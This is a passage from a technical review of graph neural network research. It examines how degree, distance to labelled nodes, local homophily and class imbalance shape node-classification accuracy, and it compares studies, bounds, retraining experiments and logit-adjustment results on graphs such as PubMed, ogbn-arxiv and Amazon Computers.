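Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) found much weaker effects of degree in an earlier study, *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*. They trained four kinds of message-passing network and an MLP on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, with 20 randomly drawn labelled nodes per class. They then sorted 1,000 test nodes into five equal groups and averaged the results over 40 trials. When they sorted by degree or by three other centrality measures, accuracy showed no clear trend except for particular combinations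 of network and graph.

The two studies may disagree less than it seems, because Subramonian and colleagues plotted the loss, which can improve without any prediction changing, while Ma, Deng and Mei measured accuracy. Citation graphs also have many nodes with only a few links, so when nodes are split into five groups, the lower groups may differ little in degree.

Distance from the training nodes did predict accuracy. Ma, Deng and Mei averaged the node features over two steps and used these averages to measure how far each test node lay from the nearest labelled node. Accuracy fell from the nearest group of test nodes to the farthest for all four message-passing networks on all three graphs, except for APPNP, a network that spreads its predictions by personalised PageRank, on Cora. Sorting by the number of links to the nearest labelled node gave a similar trend.

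They had derived this trend from a generalisation bound, a guarantee about errors on unseen nodes. In outline, for a group $m$ of test nodes,

$$\text{test error}_m \le \text{training error} + O\left(cK\epsilon_m + \dots\right),$$

where the training error also counts labelled nodes that the network gets right by only a small margin. $K$ is the number of classes, and $\epsilon_m$ is the distance from the training set of the group's most remote node, in averaged features. The constant $c$ limits how fast the probability of each class can change as the averaged features change. The argument is that the classifier has learned what nodes near a labelled node look like, and if class probabilities change slowly, this knowledge also holds a short distance away.

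The MLP's accuracy also fell with distance, although the MLP does not use the graph. Ma, Deng and Mei suspected that linked nodes have similar features, so a node far away in the graph also has unfamiliar features. They added independent noise to every node's features to weaken this similarity. The MLP's trend disappeared on Cora and PubMed and weakened on CiteSeer, while the message-passing networks' accuracy still fell with distance. This is good evidence that part of the distance effect comes from using the graph, though the experiment does not separate the effect of distance from that of homophily.

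In their last experiment, they gave each class 20 labelled nodes but favoured central nodes for one class and peripheral nodes for the others. The message-passing networks wrongly assigned many more nodes to the favoured class than they did under uniform sampling, while the MLP was much less affected. Majority nodes have more links in the block model, so even labelling the same number of randomly chosen nodes in each class could produce a milder version of this bias. In the worked graph, 20 labelled majority nodes would have about 204 links in total, and 20 labelled minority nodes about 60.

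### Neighbourhoods that are rare in the training set

A test node can have nearly the same averaged features as a labelled node and still belong to another class. In the worked graph, where the minority and majority class means are −1 and +1, a minority node with $h = 0.2$ has an expected average of $0.2 \cdot (-1) + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 0.6$, and so does a majority node with $h = 0.8$. If most labelled nodes near 0.6 are majority nodes, the classifier will misclassify the minority node.

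Mao and colleagues (2023) built a theory on cases like this. They use a block model in which each class contains two kinds of nodes, some with mostly own-class and some with mostly foreign neighbours. The raw features of the two kinds have the same distribution, but averaging separates their means by the difference in $h$ times the distance between the class means. They then extend Ma, Deng and Mei's bound. Leaving out one term that grows with $\epsilon_m$ and another that vanishes as the training set grows, it reads

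$$\text{test error}_m \le \text{training error} + O\left(\frac{K\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\left(\epsilon_m + |h_{tr} - h_m|\,\Delta\right)\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the class means before averaging, $\sigma$ describes the noise after averaging, and $h_{tr}$ and $h_m$ are the local homophilies of the training nodes and the test group. The new part is $|h_{tr} - h_m|$. Training nodes picked at random mostly have the common pattern, so test nodes with a rare pattern have the weaker guarantee.

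The derivation assumes equal degrees, and its key lemma also assumes classes of equal size, so it cannot show what class imbalance adds. With ten majority nodes for every minority node, a node at 0.6 would be even more likely to belong to the majority. The bound also does not depend on whether a group's homophily is higher or lower than that of the training nodes. If the training nodes have $h = 0.7$, a group at $h = 1$ gets the same guarantee as a group at $h = 0.4$, although in a homophilic graph the group at $h = 1$ should be much easier to classify.

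To find out which nodes message passing harms, Mao and colleagues compared a GCN with two networks that use only node features, an ordinary MLP and a Graphless Neural Network (GLNN). A GLNN is an MLP trained to reproduce a graph network's predictions, which brings its overall accuracy close to that of graph networks. An ordinary MLP can be 20 percentage points less accurate overall than a graph network, so comparing the two on single groups of nodes would be unfair.

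On PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, both feature-only networks outperformed the GCN on nodes with $h$ between 0 and 0.4, while the GCN did better on homophilic nodes. On Chameleon and Squirrel, the feature-only networks often did better than the GCN on homophilic nodes and worse on heterophilic ones, though the ordinary MLP did worse than the GCN at every homophily level on Chameleon. In the homophilic graphs, less informative features alone cannot explain the GCN's errors on low-homophily nodes, because a network with the same features and no graph does better on them.

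They also checked the two terms of the bound. For each test node, they found the labelled node with the closest averaged features and added the feature distance between the two to their difference in homophily. Accuracy fell as this sum rose across five groups of test nodes, on all four graphs and for five kinds of network. Neither term predicted accuracy as well alone. With homophily difference alone, accuracy showed no clear trend among the three closest groups on any graph. With feature distance alone, it showed no clear trend among those groups on the heterophilic graphs for the GCN and two similar networks. The sum adds quantities with different units, so their relative weights are somewhat arbitrary.

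A harsher test was to train only on nodes with the common pattern and test on nodes with a rare one. The table compares accuracy in this setting with a GCN's accuracy on random splits of the same size.

| Graph | GCN, random split | GCN, common to rare | MLP, common to rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 89.2% | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 73.0% | 34.9% | 33.2% |
| Chameleon | 75.1% | 43.4% | 34.8% |
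| Squirrel | 58.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |

The GCN lost between 26 and 38 points. This may be because the rare pattern was absent from its training data, because nodes with that pattern are harder for any classifier, or both. On PubMed the MLP was 17 points better than the GCN, so reliance on the graph clearly hurt performance there. On ogbn-arxiv the MLP was slightly worse than the GCN, which suggests that the rare-pattern papers there are also hard to classify from their features.

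Mao and colleagues also changed homophily directly. In Cora, they gave a set of test nodes up to 900 links in total to nodes of other classes, lowering the test nodes' homophily to as low as 0.19, and trained a new GCN at each stage. Accuracy on these nodes generally fell as they added links. In Squirrel, they added links within classes, raising homophily to 0.61, and accuracy generally fell there too. Adding links only to training nodes also lowered test accuracy on both graphs. The features stayed the same, so they cannot explain these results. Degree is also an unlikely explanation, because the altered nodes gained links.

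### Local against global homophily

In the same year, Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They solved exactly for the weights of a one-layer linear network on two classes. Every training node has degree $d$ and homophily $h$, and the features carry no noise. For a test node with local homophily $h_t$, the score of the true class minus the score of the other class is

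$$1 + \frac{2d(h_t - h)}{1 + d(2h-1)}.$$

In a homophilic graph, the denominator is positive, so the margin shrinks as $h_t$ falls below $h$. In a strongly heterophilic graph, the denominator is negative, so the margin shrinks as $h_t$ rises.

This suggests that the distance from global homophily decides a node's fate, but setting the expression to zero gives a simpler rule. In a homophilic graph, the network is right whenever

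$$h_t > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2d},$$

which does not depend on $h$. It amounts to a vote among the node and its neighbours, and in a strongly heterophilic graph the inequality reverses. Global homophily therefore sets the direction of the rule and the size of the margin, but not the point at which predictions flip. Among minority nodes of the worked graph that have three neighbours, the rule would classify 26% correctly and 30% wrongly, with a tie for the remaining 44%. Almost no majority node would lose the vote.

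In this model, low-degree nodes face a more lenient threshold because a node's own feature has more weight when there are fewer messages. This is the opposite of degree bias. The model has no noise for extra neighbours to average out, so it captures only part of the effect of degree.

Loveland and colleagues then generated graphs of 5,000 nodes in which half of the nodes had a randomly drawn local homophily. F1 was highest on nodes whose local homophily was near the global level, and it often fell further from that level. The gap could shrink when three quarters of the nodes had random local homophily, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of training examples for unusual neighbourhoods. On nodes far from the global level, networks that keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours' scored up to 0.5 higher in F1.

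Each network's score on real graphs is its F1 minus that of an MLP, because features may be more informative at some homophily levels than at others. On Squirrel, the MLP's own F1 did vary considerably with homophily. On Cora and Coauthor CS, the networks' advantage over the MLP fell by nearly 0.6 from nodes near the global homophily to nodes far from it, where the networks did worse than the MLP. The drop was between 0.2 and 0.4 on Squirrel and the small Wisconsin graph. The Wisconsin result is weak evidence because the graph had fewer than three test nodes in the homophily ranges above 0.6.

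### Why these properties are hard to separate

The worked graph is an extreme example of how class, degree and homophily coincide. About 107 of its 1,100 nodes have at most four neighbours, and 82 of these belong to the minority, which makes up 9% of the graph. About 60 minority nodes have more neighbours from outside their class than from within it, and practically no majority node does. A researcher who compared the nodes by degree would therefore mostly be comparing classes, and one who compared them by homophily would be comparing classes almost exclusively.

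The same problem occurs in real graphs, though less neatly. Subramonian and colleagues note that the low-degree nodes of CiteSeer are concentrated in a few classes, so part of its degree gap could be a gap between classes. Distance to labelled nodes also overlaps with the other properties. A node with few links has fewer short paths to any labelled node, and averaging over neighbours from other classes moves a node's representation away from those of the labelled nodes in its own class.

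Each study controls for some of this and leaves the rest mixed:

| Study | Groups test nodes by | What the design separates | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | class and foreign neighbours | the effect of label counts, because the graph stays fixed | neighbours and unusual features |
| Subramonian and colleagues | degree | homophily and number of neighbours, in theory only | degree, class and homophily in the real graphs |
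| Ma, Deng and Mei | distance from training nodes | distance in the graph and distance in features, through added noise | distance, homophily and class |
| Mao and colleagues | local homophily | use of the graph and difficulty of the features, through MLPs and added links | homophily, rarity and class |
| Loveland and colleagues | local homophily compared with global | the same, by subtracting the MLP's score | homophily, degree and class in the real graphs |

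Subtracting an MLP's score accounts for features that are hard to classify, but low-homophily nodes could still come mostly from classes that a GCN handles badly for some other reason.

Comparing nodes of the same class would help show whether class composition explains the errors on nodes with foreign neighbours. Of these five studies, Liu and colleagues come closest to this comparison. Their plots for PubMed show accuracy falling within each class as foreign neighbours increase. On the same graph, Ness and colleagues found that a GCN's macro-F1 was 0.364 lower on low-homophily nodes than on the whole test set, and that adjusting for class composition left this gap unchanged. So on PubMed, at least, class composition does not explain why a GCN does worse on nodes among foreign neighbours.

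## Is the failure in the representation or in the classifier?

A minority node may be misclassified because averaging destroyed the information about its class, so that no boundary could place it correctly, or because training drew the boundary in the wrong place even though the node's representation still contains that information. In the GraphSB paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the representations and argue that equalising the number of nodes in each class cannot repair them. Gradient dominance instead explains the failure by a misplaced boundary.

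In the worked graph, both the representation and the classifier are at fault. After one averaging step with proportional labels, the minority error is 59%. The position of the classifier's boundary accounts for 26 points of that error, averaging for 17, and features that already overlapped before averaging for the remaining 16. Moving the boundary to its equally weighted position would remove the 26 points but misclassify about 110 more majority nodes.

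### Freezing the network

Nobody knows the two distributions on a real graph, so researchers test by experiment whether the representation or the classifier is at fault. They train a network as usual, freeze it, and replace only the last layer, which turns node representations into class scores. They train the new layer with a loss that gives more weight to the badly classified nodes. If the network then classifies these nodes correctly, the representations already contained the necessary information and the old classifier was at fault.

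Even if retraining the classifier fails, the representation may still contain the information needed to separate the classes. A single linear layer can only draw flat boundaries, so it misses information that needs a curved one. The new layer may also have too few labelled examples, or the training method may not suit the task.

Ness and colleagues, who applied the test to nodes with unusual neighbourhoods, acknowledge this limit, and two of their results show it. On Amazon-ratings, a graph of products, retraining a GCN's last layer lowered macro-F1 on highly homophilic nodes by 0.245. The original layer had scored higher on the same representations, so they must have contained the information. On PubMed, retraining the last layer of GraphSAGE, a network that keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' average, raised macro-F1 on low-homophily nodes by 0.116 with one balancing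 method and by 0.007 with another.

### Are nodes with rare neighbourhoods harder?

Before testing where the information goes, Ness and colleagues asked which nodes are hard to classify. They registered their methods in July 2026, before running the experiments. They tested an MLP and six graph networks: a GCN, GraphSAGE, three networks designed for heterophily (H2GCN-2, GPR-GNN and ACM-GCN), and LINKX, which does not average neighbours' features. They trained each model 30 times on each of five graphs, varying the data split and the random seed.

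They sorted nodes into four equal-width bins of local homophily, merging any bin with less than 1% of the nodes into its neighbour. The "tail" is the bin at the uncommon end, which is the lowest bin if the graph's mean local homophily is above 0.5 and the highest bin otherwise. The tail gap is macro-F1 on the whole test set minus macro-F1 on the tail, so a positive gap means the tail is harder.

Because the tail may contain more nodes from difficult classes, they also computed a class-adjusted gap. It uses the model's accuracy on each class within the tail, but weights the classes by their share of the whole test set. Suppose a model correctly classifies 60% of the minority nodes and 90% of the majority nodes in the tail. If half of the tail's nodes are minority nodes, the model's accuracy on the tail is 75%. If minority nodes make up 10% of the whole test set, its adjusted accuracy is 87%.

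| Graph | Mean $h$ | Tail | Share of nodes in tail | Adjusted gap, MLP | Adjusted gap, six graph networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.79 | $h$ below 0.25 | 13.7% | 0.197 | 0.298 to 0.364 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.64 | $h$ below 0.25 | 17.9% | 0.106 | 0.179 to 0.366 |
| Roman-empire | 0.05 | $h$ of 0.5 or more | 4.5% | −0.022 | −0.096 to 0.106 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.38 | $h$ of 0.75 or more | 12.0% | −0.185 | −0.509 to −0.285 |
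| arxiv-year | 0.29 | $h$ of 0.75 or more | 12.9% | 0.015 | 0.001 to 0.061 |

On the two homophilic graphs, every model did worse on low-homophily nodes, and the adjustment changed no gap by more than 0.02. In every class, these nodes are harder to classify than the others.

The results on the heterophilic graphs were less clear. Rare homophilic nodes were much easier than average on Amazon-ratings and slightly harder on arxiv-year. On Roman-empire, a graph of words from an encyclopedia article, most models seemed to do worse on the tail, but after the adjustment some gaps were positive and others negative. That result became less conclusive when Ness and colleagues departed from their registered plan by dropping a rule that excluded classes with fewer than ten test nodes in the tail.

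Class composition can reverse a comparison. On arxiv-year, all seven models had higher raw accuracy on the homophilic tail, by 7 to 27 percentage points, but slightly lower accuracy there after adjustment for class composition.

The MLP outscored every graph network on the low-homophily tail of both homophilic graphs, so using the graph hurt classification of these nodes. But the MLP also had a gap of 0.197 on PubMed, which shows that these nodes are also harder to classify from their features alone. The networks designed for heterophily had somewhat smaller gaps than the GCN and GraphSAGE on the homophilic graphs, but no consistent advantage on the others.

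### Changing one neighbour at a time

A rewiring experiment separates low homophily from rarity more directly. Ness and colleagues changed the graph around the tail nodes of PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and arxiv-year without retraining their already trained GCN and GraphSAGE networks. They exchanged one neighbour of each selected node to move the node's local homophily toward the graph's mean. A control made the same number of exchanges without changing the selected nodes' homophily. Both procedures kept every node's degree the same. They repeated this for 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the tail.

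Moving toward the mean makes a node's neighbourhood more common in all three graphs. On PubMed and ogbn-arxiv it also raises homophily, and the networks did better than with the control at every step. On arxiv-year it lowers homophily, and they did worse at every step. If rarity were the main problem, the arxiv-year nodes should have become easier to classify.

This weakens, but does not refute, the claim from Mao and colleagues and Loveland and colleagues that nodes are hard to classify because their homophily differs from that of most nodes. Low homophily and rarity coincide on the homophilic graphs, so the tail gaps fit either explanation. The heterophilic graphs may also be a weak test. When there are several classes, a node's own class can still be the most common among its neighbours even if mean $h$ is below 0.5, so a network can sensibly learn that neighbours tend to agree. Loveland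 and colleagues' theory predicts trouble for homophilic nodes only where linked nodes strongly tend to have different classes. The edges of arxiv-year, with an adjusted homophily of 0.01, show almost no tendency either way. The study also left out Squirrel and Chameleon, the graphs on which Mao and colleagues had found homophilic nodes harder to classify.

### How much does retraining recover?

In the second half of the study, Ness and colleagues divided each network into an encoder, which uses the graph, and a head, which does not. The head has one hidden layer followed by the final linear layer. They then retrained three parts in turn: the final layer, the whole head, and the full network from scratch. Each time they used GroupDRO, a training method that keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, with the homophily bins as the groups.

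The table gives macro-F1 on the low-homophily tail of PubMed for three of the networks.

| Network | Ordinary training | New last layer | New head | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.512 | 0.537 | 0.620 | 0.634 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.532 | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| ACM-GCN | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 0.658 |

The recovered share is the gain from retraining a part divided by the gain from retraining everything. For the GCN, a new last layer recovers $0.025/0.122$, about 20%, and a new head recovers 89%. The encoder had therefore kept most of the usable information about these nodes, and the head's hidden layer had discarded it or put it in a form that a linear layer could not use. For the ACM-GCN, most of the gain required a new encoder, or at least a better way of retraining the old one. Switching to logistic regression on samples balanced by class and homophily raised the ACM-GCN's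 score from its frozen representations to 0.593, which is 36% of the full gain instead of 5%.

Ness and colleagues tested six graph networks on five graphs, for 30 combinations. They interpreted the share of the full-retraining gain that partial retraining recovered only in the 17 combinations where full retraining gained at least 0.03 and the partial gain was statistically significant. Retraining the last layer recovered more than 70% of the full gain in eight of the 17, and retraining the head did so in 13. Twelve of the 17 are on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv and four are on Roman-empire, so there is little evidence for the other two graphs. Gains on the tail often came with losses on the remaining nodes, as in the worked graph.

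Full retraining does not set an upper limit on the gain. On ogbn-arxiv, training a new head for GPR-GNN gained 1.73 times as much as training a new network, so "achievable gain" here means only what one training method achieved.

The study's GCN also differs from Kipf and Welling's in that it has five blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, so a node's own features can reach the head without passing through any average. This probably makes a node's class easier to recover from its representation than it would be in a plain GCN. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer from poor predictions alone that message passing has erased a node's class.

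GroupDRO gives a group more weight when its loss is high, so it would help a common but difficult group in the same way as a rare one. Successful retraining with GroupDRO therefore does not support the explanation that rarity causes the failure.

### Why this does not settle the question for minority classes

Low-homophily nodes occur in every class. Correcting a low-homophily minority node may require moving the decision boundary toward the majority, while correcting a low-homophily majority node requires moving it the other way. Any recovery must therefore come from reading the representations differently. A bias against a small class could be corrected much more simply, by adding a constant to that class's score for every node.

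The study's design also leaves out much of what matters for class imbalance. The adjusted gaps hold class composition fixed, and the retraining loss balances homophily bins rather than classes. Half of the nodes had training labels on all three heterophilic graphs. In the PubMed experiment by Liu and colleagues, the minority class had only two labelled nodes, too few to retrain a last layer reliably even with a perfect encoder.

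The direct equivalent for minority classes is classifier retraining (cRT), which freezes the network and retrains the last layer with the classes balanced. *Diving into Unified Data-Model Sparsity for Class-Imbalanced Graph Representation Learning* (2022), for example, includes cRT among nine baselines on five imbalanced graphs. A related and more widely reported test requires no new training.

### Correcting the scores after training

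Post-hoc logit adjustment changes the class scores of a finished network. (Logits are the scores that go into the softmax.) If $\pi_c$ is the share of training labels in class $c$, it replaces the score $z_c$ by

$$z_c - \tau\log\pi_c,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength. With 10 minority and 100 majority labels and $\tau = 1$, the minority's score rises by $\ln 10 = 2.3$ relative to the majority's. In the worked graph, this moves the boundary back to its equally weighted position.

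*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) points out that the correction moves the boundary without changing the representation, so it depends on the quality and calibration of the scores. If an overconfident network's scores are twice as large as they should be, a shift of 2.3 moves the boundary only as far as a shift of 1.15 would with calibrated scores.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Imbalance in Semi-Supervised Node Classification*, tested PC Softmax, a correction of this kind, on many graphs. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after the correction.

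| Graph | Network | Ratio of labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 10 | 62.8% | 68.0% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 10 | 38.7% | 50.2% |
| PubMed | GCN | 10 | 65.6% | 72.5% |
| PubMed | GraphSAGE | 100 | 62.3% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Computers | GraphSAGE | 100 | 55.9% | 76.0% |
| Amazon Computers | GCN | as in the graph | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Coauthor CS | GCN | as in the graph | 84.9% | 88.4% |
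| ogbn-arxiv | GCN | 775 | 50.2% | 50.2% |

Gains of 5 to 20 points from a constant per class are strong evidence that much of the bias in these experiments lies in the boundary. But in the first five rows, the researchers created the imbalance by removing labels, as Liu and colleagues did, so these rows measure only label imbalance, the fault that the correction should fix.

When the number of labels per class is proportional to the graph's class sizes, the gains are about 3 points. On Amazon Computers, macro-F1 fell from 77.1% to 75.2% at the same time, presumably because the corrected network wrongly assigned more majority nodes to small classes.

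On ogbn-arxiv the correction had no effect, and giving minority classes more weight during training had almost none. This is consistent with a loss of information in the representations, but neither a failed correction nor a failed retraining proves it. Zeng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Pure Node Selection for Imbalanced Graph Node Classification*, also report mixed results for GCNs at an imbalance ratio of 100. PC Softmax raised balanced accuracy by about 13 points on a version of Cora and 9 on one of CiteSeer, but lowered it on one of PubMed.

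Yan and colleagues also replaced the classifier. They grouped the representations of the unlabelled nodes into 200 clusters and gave each cluster the class whose labelled nodes had the nearest average representation. On Cora and Amazon Computers, this method was more accurate than the trained classifier when labels were imbalanced, although both methods became less accurate at imbalance ratios of 50 and 100.

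The comparison suggests that the classifier was the weaker part. However, it used accuracy over all unlabelled nodes, so it does not show how much each minority class gained. It too relied on removing labels, whereas in the worked graph the minority class really is small. There, assigning each node to the nearest class mean would lower the minority's error from 59% to 29% but raise the error over all nodes from 6% to 17%.

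### A neutral input

Logit adjustment estimates the network's bias from label counts, whereas *NeuBM* (Gu, Qiao and Luo, 2025) uses the network's scores on an artificial "neutral" graph. It gives this graph the average size and edge density of the training data and draws the node features from a Gaussian with the data's overall mean and covariance. It then subtracts the network's scores on the neutral graph from its scores on the real one. If a network gives the neutral graph a score of 2.0 for the large class and −0.3 for the small one, the subtraction raises the small class by 2.3 relative to the large one, as in the example above.

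On Cora, NeuBM reached a macro-F1 of 0.712, against 0.521 for a plain GCN. Its F1 on the smallest class was 0.660, compared with 0.520 for TAM, the strongest competing method. On Amazon Computers, macro-F1 rose from 0.534 to 0.670.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of moving the boundary, so the apparently large gain may not come from that step alone. Gu and colleagues describe NeuBM as a correction for trained networks, but they also update the neutral graph during training. Their scores for Cora without the subtraction are 0.521, 0.602 or 0.652, depending on the experiment, so the subtraction itself may add anywhere from 0.06 to 0.19.

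NeuBM's theory also has problems. Subtracting the neutral graph's scores can only work if the network favours some classes even on that graph, because softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. Yet Gu and colleagues assume that the neutral graph gets about the same score for every class. Subtracting the same vector from every node also leaves the distances between nodes unchanged, so it can't bring the classes' representations closer together, as they claim to prove it does. NeuBM's correction step is therefore evidence about the classifier only.

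### Can training damage the representations too?

These tests all treat the representation as fixed and assume that label imbalance distorts only the boundary. But the same loss trains both, so scarce labels can also harm the representations. Yan and colleagues tested this on Cora by training a graph network and an MLP with 50 labels per class, then continuing with 100 labels for four classes and 30 for the other three. The graph network's class centres moved closer together and its minority clusters spread out when its encoder kept training, but the clusters stayed compact when they froze the encoder. The MLP's representations hardly changed in either case.

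The graph was the same throughout, so the damage came from training on imbalanced labels, not from a change in any node's neighbours. The evidence is thin, since it rests largely on two-dimensional plots of the representations for one graph at a mild imbalance ratio of 3.3.

Yan and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why imbalance spreads out minority-class representations, but it does not fit this experiment. The proof assumes that a higher imbalance ratio gives minority nodes more majority neighbours, whereas they define the ratio by labelled nodes, and removing labels does not change a node's neighbours.

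## When does message passing help the smaller classes?

Message passing helps a smaller class when its nodes have many neighbours and the mix of classes among those neighbours differs clearly from the mix around other nodes. In the worked graph, a minority node had only three neighbours, and plain averaging doubled the minority's error. Nodes in small classes of real graphs can have many more neighbours.

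### The Amazon Computers graph

Subedi and colleagues compared a two-layer GCN with logistic regression, a linear classifier that uses only a product's features (here, words from its reviews). With 10% of the training labels, which left about 23 labelled products in the smallest class and about 410 in the largest, the GCN reached a macro-F1 of 0.835 and logistic regression 0.775. With all the labels, the scores were 0.853 and 0.833.

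The paper gives only the largest and smallest class sizes, but we can rank the classes by number of links using its figures on each class's neighbours. The links between classes 1 and 4 make up 29.0% of class 1's links and 6.9% of class 4's, so class 4 has 29.0/6.9 = 4.2 times as many links as class 1. Repeating this for the other classes gives the shares of links below. The average class homophily weighted by these shares is 77.7%, which matches the figure reported for the whole graph. The last two columns show the GCN's F1 minus logistic regression's, in points.

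| Class | Share of links | Local homophily | F1 of logistic regression, 10% of labels | GCN gain, 10% of labels | GCN gain, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 85.9% | 0.877 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 14% | 66.5% | 0.764 | −3.4 | +1.5 |
| 1 | 12% | 60.4% | 0.830 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 8% | 88.8% | 0.877 | +6.1 | +3.5 |
| 6 | 4% | 51.1% | 0.455 | +11.7 | +3.9 |
| 7 | 3% | 90.5% | 0.849 | +2.0 | +3.9 |
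| 3 | 3% | 50.9% | 0.849 | −3.0 | −9.8 |
| 0 | 2% | 66.9% | 0.661 | +22.8 | +14.0 |
| 5 | 2% | 91.5% | 0.830 | +11.6 | +4.5 |
| 9 | 2% | 77.9% | 0.754 | +9.9 | −2.3 |

With few labels, message passing gained the six classes with the fewest links 9 points on average and the other four about 1. This contradicts the view that message passing always harms minorities. With all the labels, the six small classes gained only 2.4 points on average, and nearly all of that came from class 0, so the advantage for small classes depends heavily on label scarcity. These per-class scores are noisy, since the smallest class has only about 58 test products.

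Class 4 is almost certainly the largest class, as it holds half of all link ends. It is also the most common foreign neighbour of six of the other nine classes, including 1 and 3. Subedi and colleagues suggest that it is a broad category that people buy together with many others. For class 3, size alone explains the pattern, since class 4 supplies 49% of its foreign neighbours and holds 52% of the link ends outside class 3. Class 1 seems to have a special connection to class 4, which supplies 73% of its foreign neighbours, compared with the 57% expected from class 4's size.

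This graph favours its small classes partly because it is dense. The average product has 36 neighbours, and the average is about 30 in the smallest class, well above the 8.3 that a minority node needed in the worked graph. The small classes also link to themselves far more than a block model with a single $p$ would predict. Such a model, fitted to the largest class, gives the smallest class a local homophily of about 0.18, but classes 5 and 9, which have the fewest links, have local homophilies of 0.92 and 0.78.

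The links alone identify most classes. When Subedi and colleagues replaced all the features with random numbers, logistic regression's macro-F1 fell from 0.833 to 0.079, while the GCN's went from 0.853 to 0.859. Macro-F1 counts all ten classes equally, so the links must help identify the small ones too. Subedi and colleagues describe the mechanism as a vote among neighbours, but random features carry no information about a neighbour's class. More likely, the random vectors act as identifiers. Products that share neighbours get similar averages, so the network can match an unlabelled product to labelled ones in the same part of the graph.

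Message passing can help a small class while hurting a larger one. Logistic regression misclassified 47.4% of class 6 as class 8, and 9.7% of class 8 as class 6. With the GCN, these rates were 19.2% and 18.6%. Class 8 has almost four times as many links as class 6. If it also has about four times as many products, the GCN made slightly more errors between the two classes in total than logistic regression did, even though class 6 gained 11.7 points.

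### Small classes have more to gain and more to lose

A formula in Wang, Guo and colleagues' theory of heterophily shows why averaging can affect small classes so strongly in either direction. Let $x$ be the distance between two class means divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the boundary lies where both classes are equally likely, the share of correctly classified nodes is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{x}{2} - \frac{\ln\rho}{x}\right) \text{ for the minority,} \qquad \Phi\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{\ln\rho}{x}\right) \text{ for the majority,}$$

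where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Averaging changes $x$. The table starts from $x = 2$ and $\rho = 10$, as in the worked graph before averaging.

| Effect of averaging on $x$ | Minority correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 4% | 99.7% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 44% | 98.4% |
| Raises it by half | 77% | 98.8% |
| Doubles it | 92% | 99.5% |

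The majority's accuracy hardly changes, while the minority's ranges from almost zero to over 90%. Wang, Guo and colleagues say larger classes benefit more as separation grows, but their own formula gives the result in the table. The calculation assumes that averaging leaves equal noise in both classes and that training weights each node equally. Subedi and colleagues weighted the classes instead, which removes most of the $\ln\rho$ term. In their study, the small classes probably gained more because it is hard to learn 767 word weights from a few dozen labelled products.

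### Low homophily and strong features

Subedi and colleagues propose that a GCN does worse than a classifier without the graph when a class has low homophily and its features are already strong. They count homophily as low below 0.70, and features as strong if logistic regression reaches an average F1 above 0.85 across three label settings. For these classes, the GCN lost 2.3 points on average, while it gained in the other three groups.

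That group contains only classes 1 and 3. Class 1 gained 0.7 points and class 3 lost 5.3, so the average loss comes entirely from class 3. Class 1 barely qualifies as having strong features, with an F1 of 0.853. Classes 4 and 8 also lost a little, although the rule predicts that the GCN will help them. The evidence for a general rule is weak because it comes from one class in one graph with one kind of network.

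The best evidence for this comes from class 3, where adding labels improved logistic regression from 0.849 to 0.913 while the GCN stayed at about 0.82. The features became more useful with more labels, but the GCN kept mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours, half of which came from other classes.

The rule also has some theoretical support, though not from the simplest model. There, averaging helps a node if $|\lambda|\sqrt{d} > 1$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the distance between the class means that survives one step, and the strength of the features does not appear. It does appear once nodes of the same class differ in their mix of neighbours. Wang, Guo and colleagues' formula for the effective number of neighbours is

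$$d_{eff} = \frac{d}{1 + \dfrac{d\,x^2\delta^2}{2}},$$

where $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the mix. With stronger features, $x$ is larger, and a few extra foreign neighbours move a node's average further relative to the noise.

Suppose two equal classes have 30 neighbours per node and $\delta = 0.2$. The error rates before and after one averaging step are:

| | Error before averaging | After, $h = 0.7$ | After, $h = 0.95$ |
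|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features ($x = 2$) | 16% | 12% | 0.4% |
| Strong features ($x = 4$) | 2.3% | 9% | 0.1% |

Averaging hurts only in the case that Subedi and colleagues' rule singles out.

### When heterophily is harmless

Low homophily does not always harm performance, regardless of how strong the features are. Ma and colleagues argue that a GCN can work well on a heterophilic graph if nodes of the same class have similar mixes of neighbours and different classes have different mixes. Neighbours from other classes then shift the representations of all nodes in a class in the same way, so the class stays clustered in a different part of the representation space.

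With two classes, the mix is a single number, so one class can only differ from the other by having more or fewer majority neighbours. With more classes, two of them can have the same local homophily and very different prospects. Consider four classes whose nodes all have the same degree:

| Class | Nodes | Neighbours in A | In B | In C | In D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
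| B | 200 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| C | 100 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| D | 100 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Classes C and D are equally small, and both have a local homophily of 0.2. By Wang, Guo and colleagues' criterion, averaging makes two classes easier to separate if the degree exceeds 2 divided by the squared distance between their rows in the table. Two neighbours are enough to make D easier to separate from every other class, but C needs 70 because its row is so close to that of the large class A. A small class is therefore most at risk when its neighbourhoods resemble those of a large class, which local homophily alone does not reveal.

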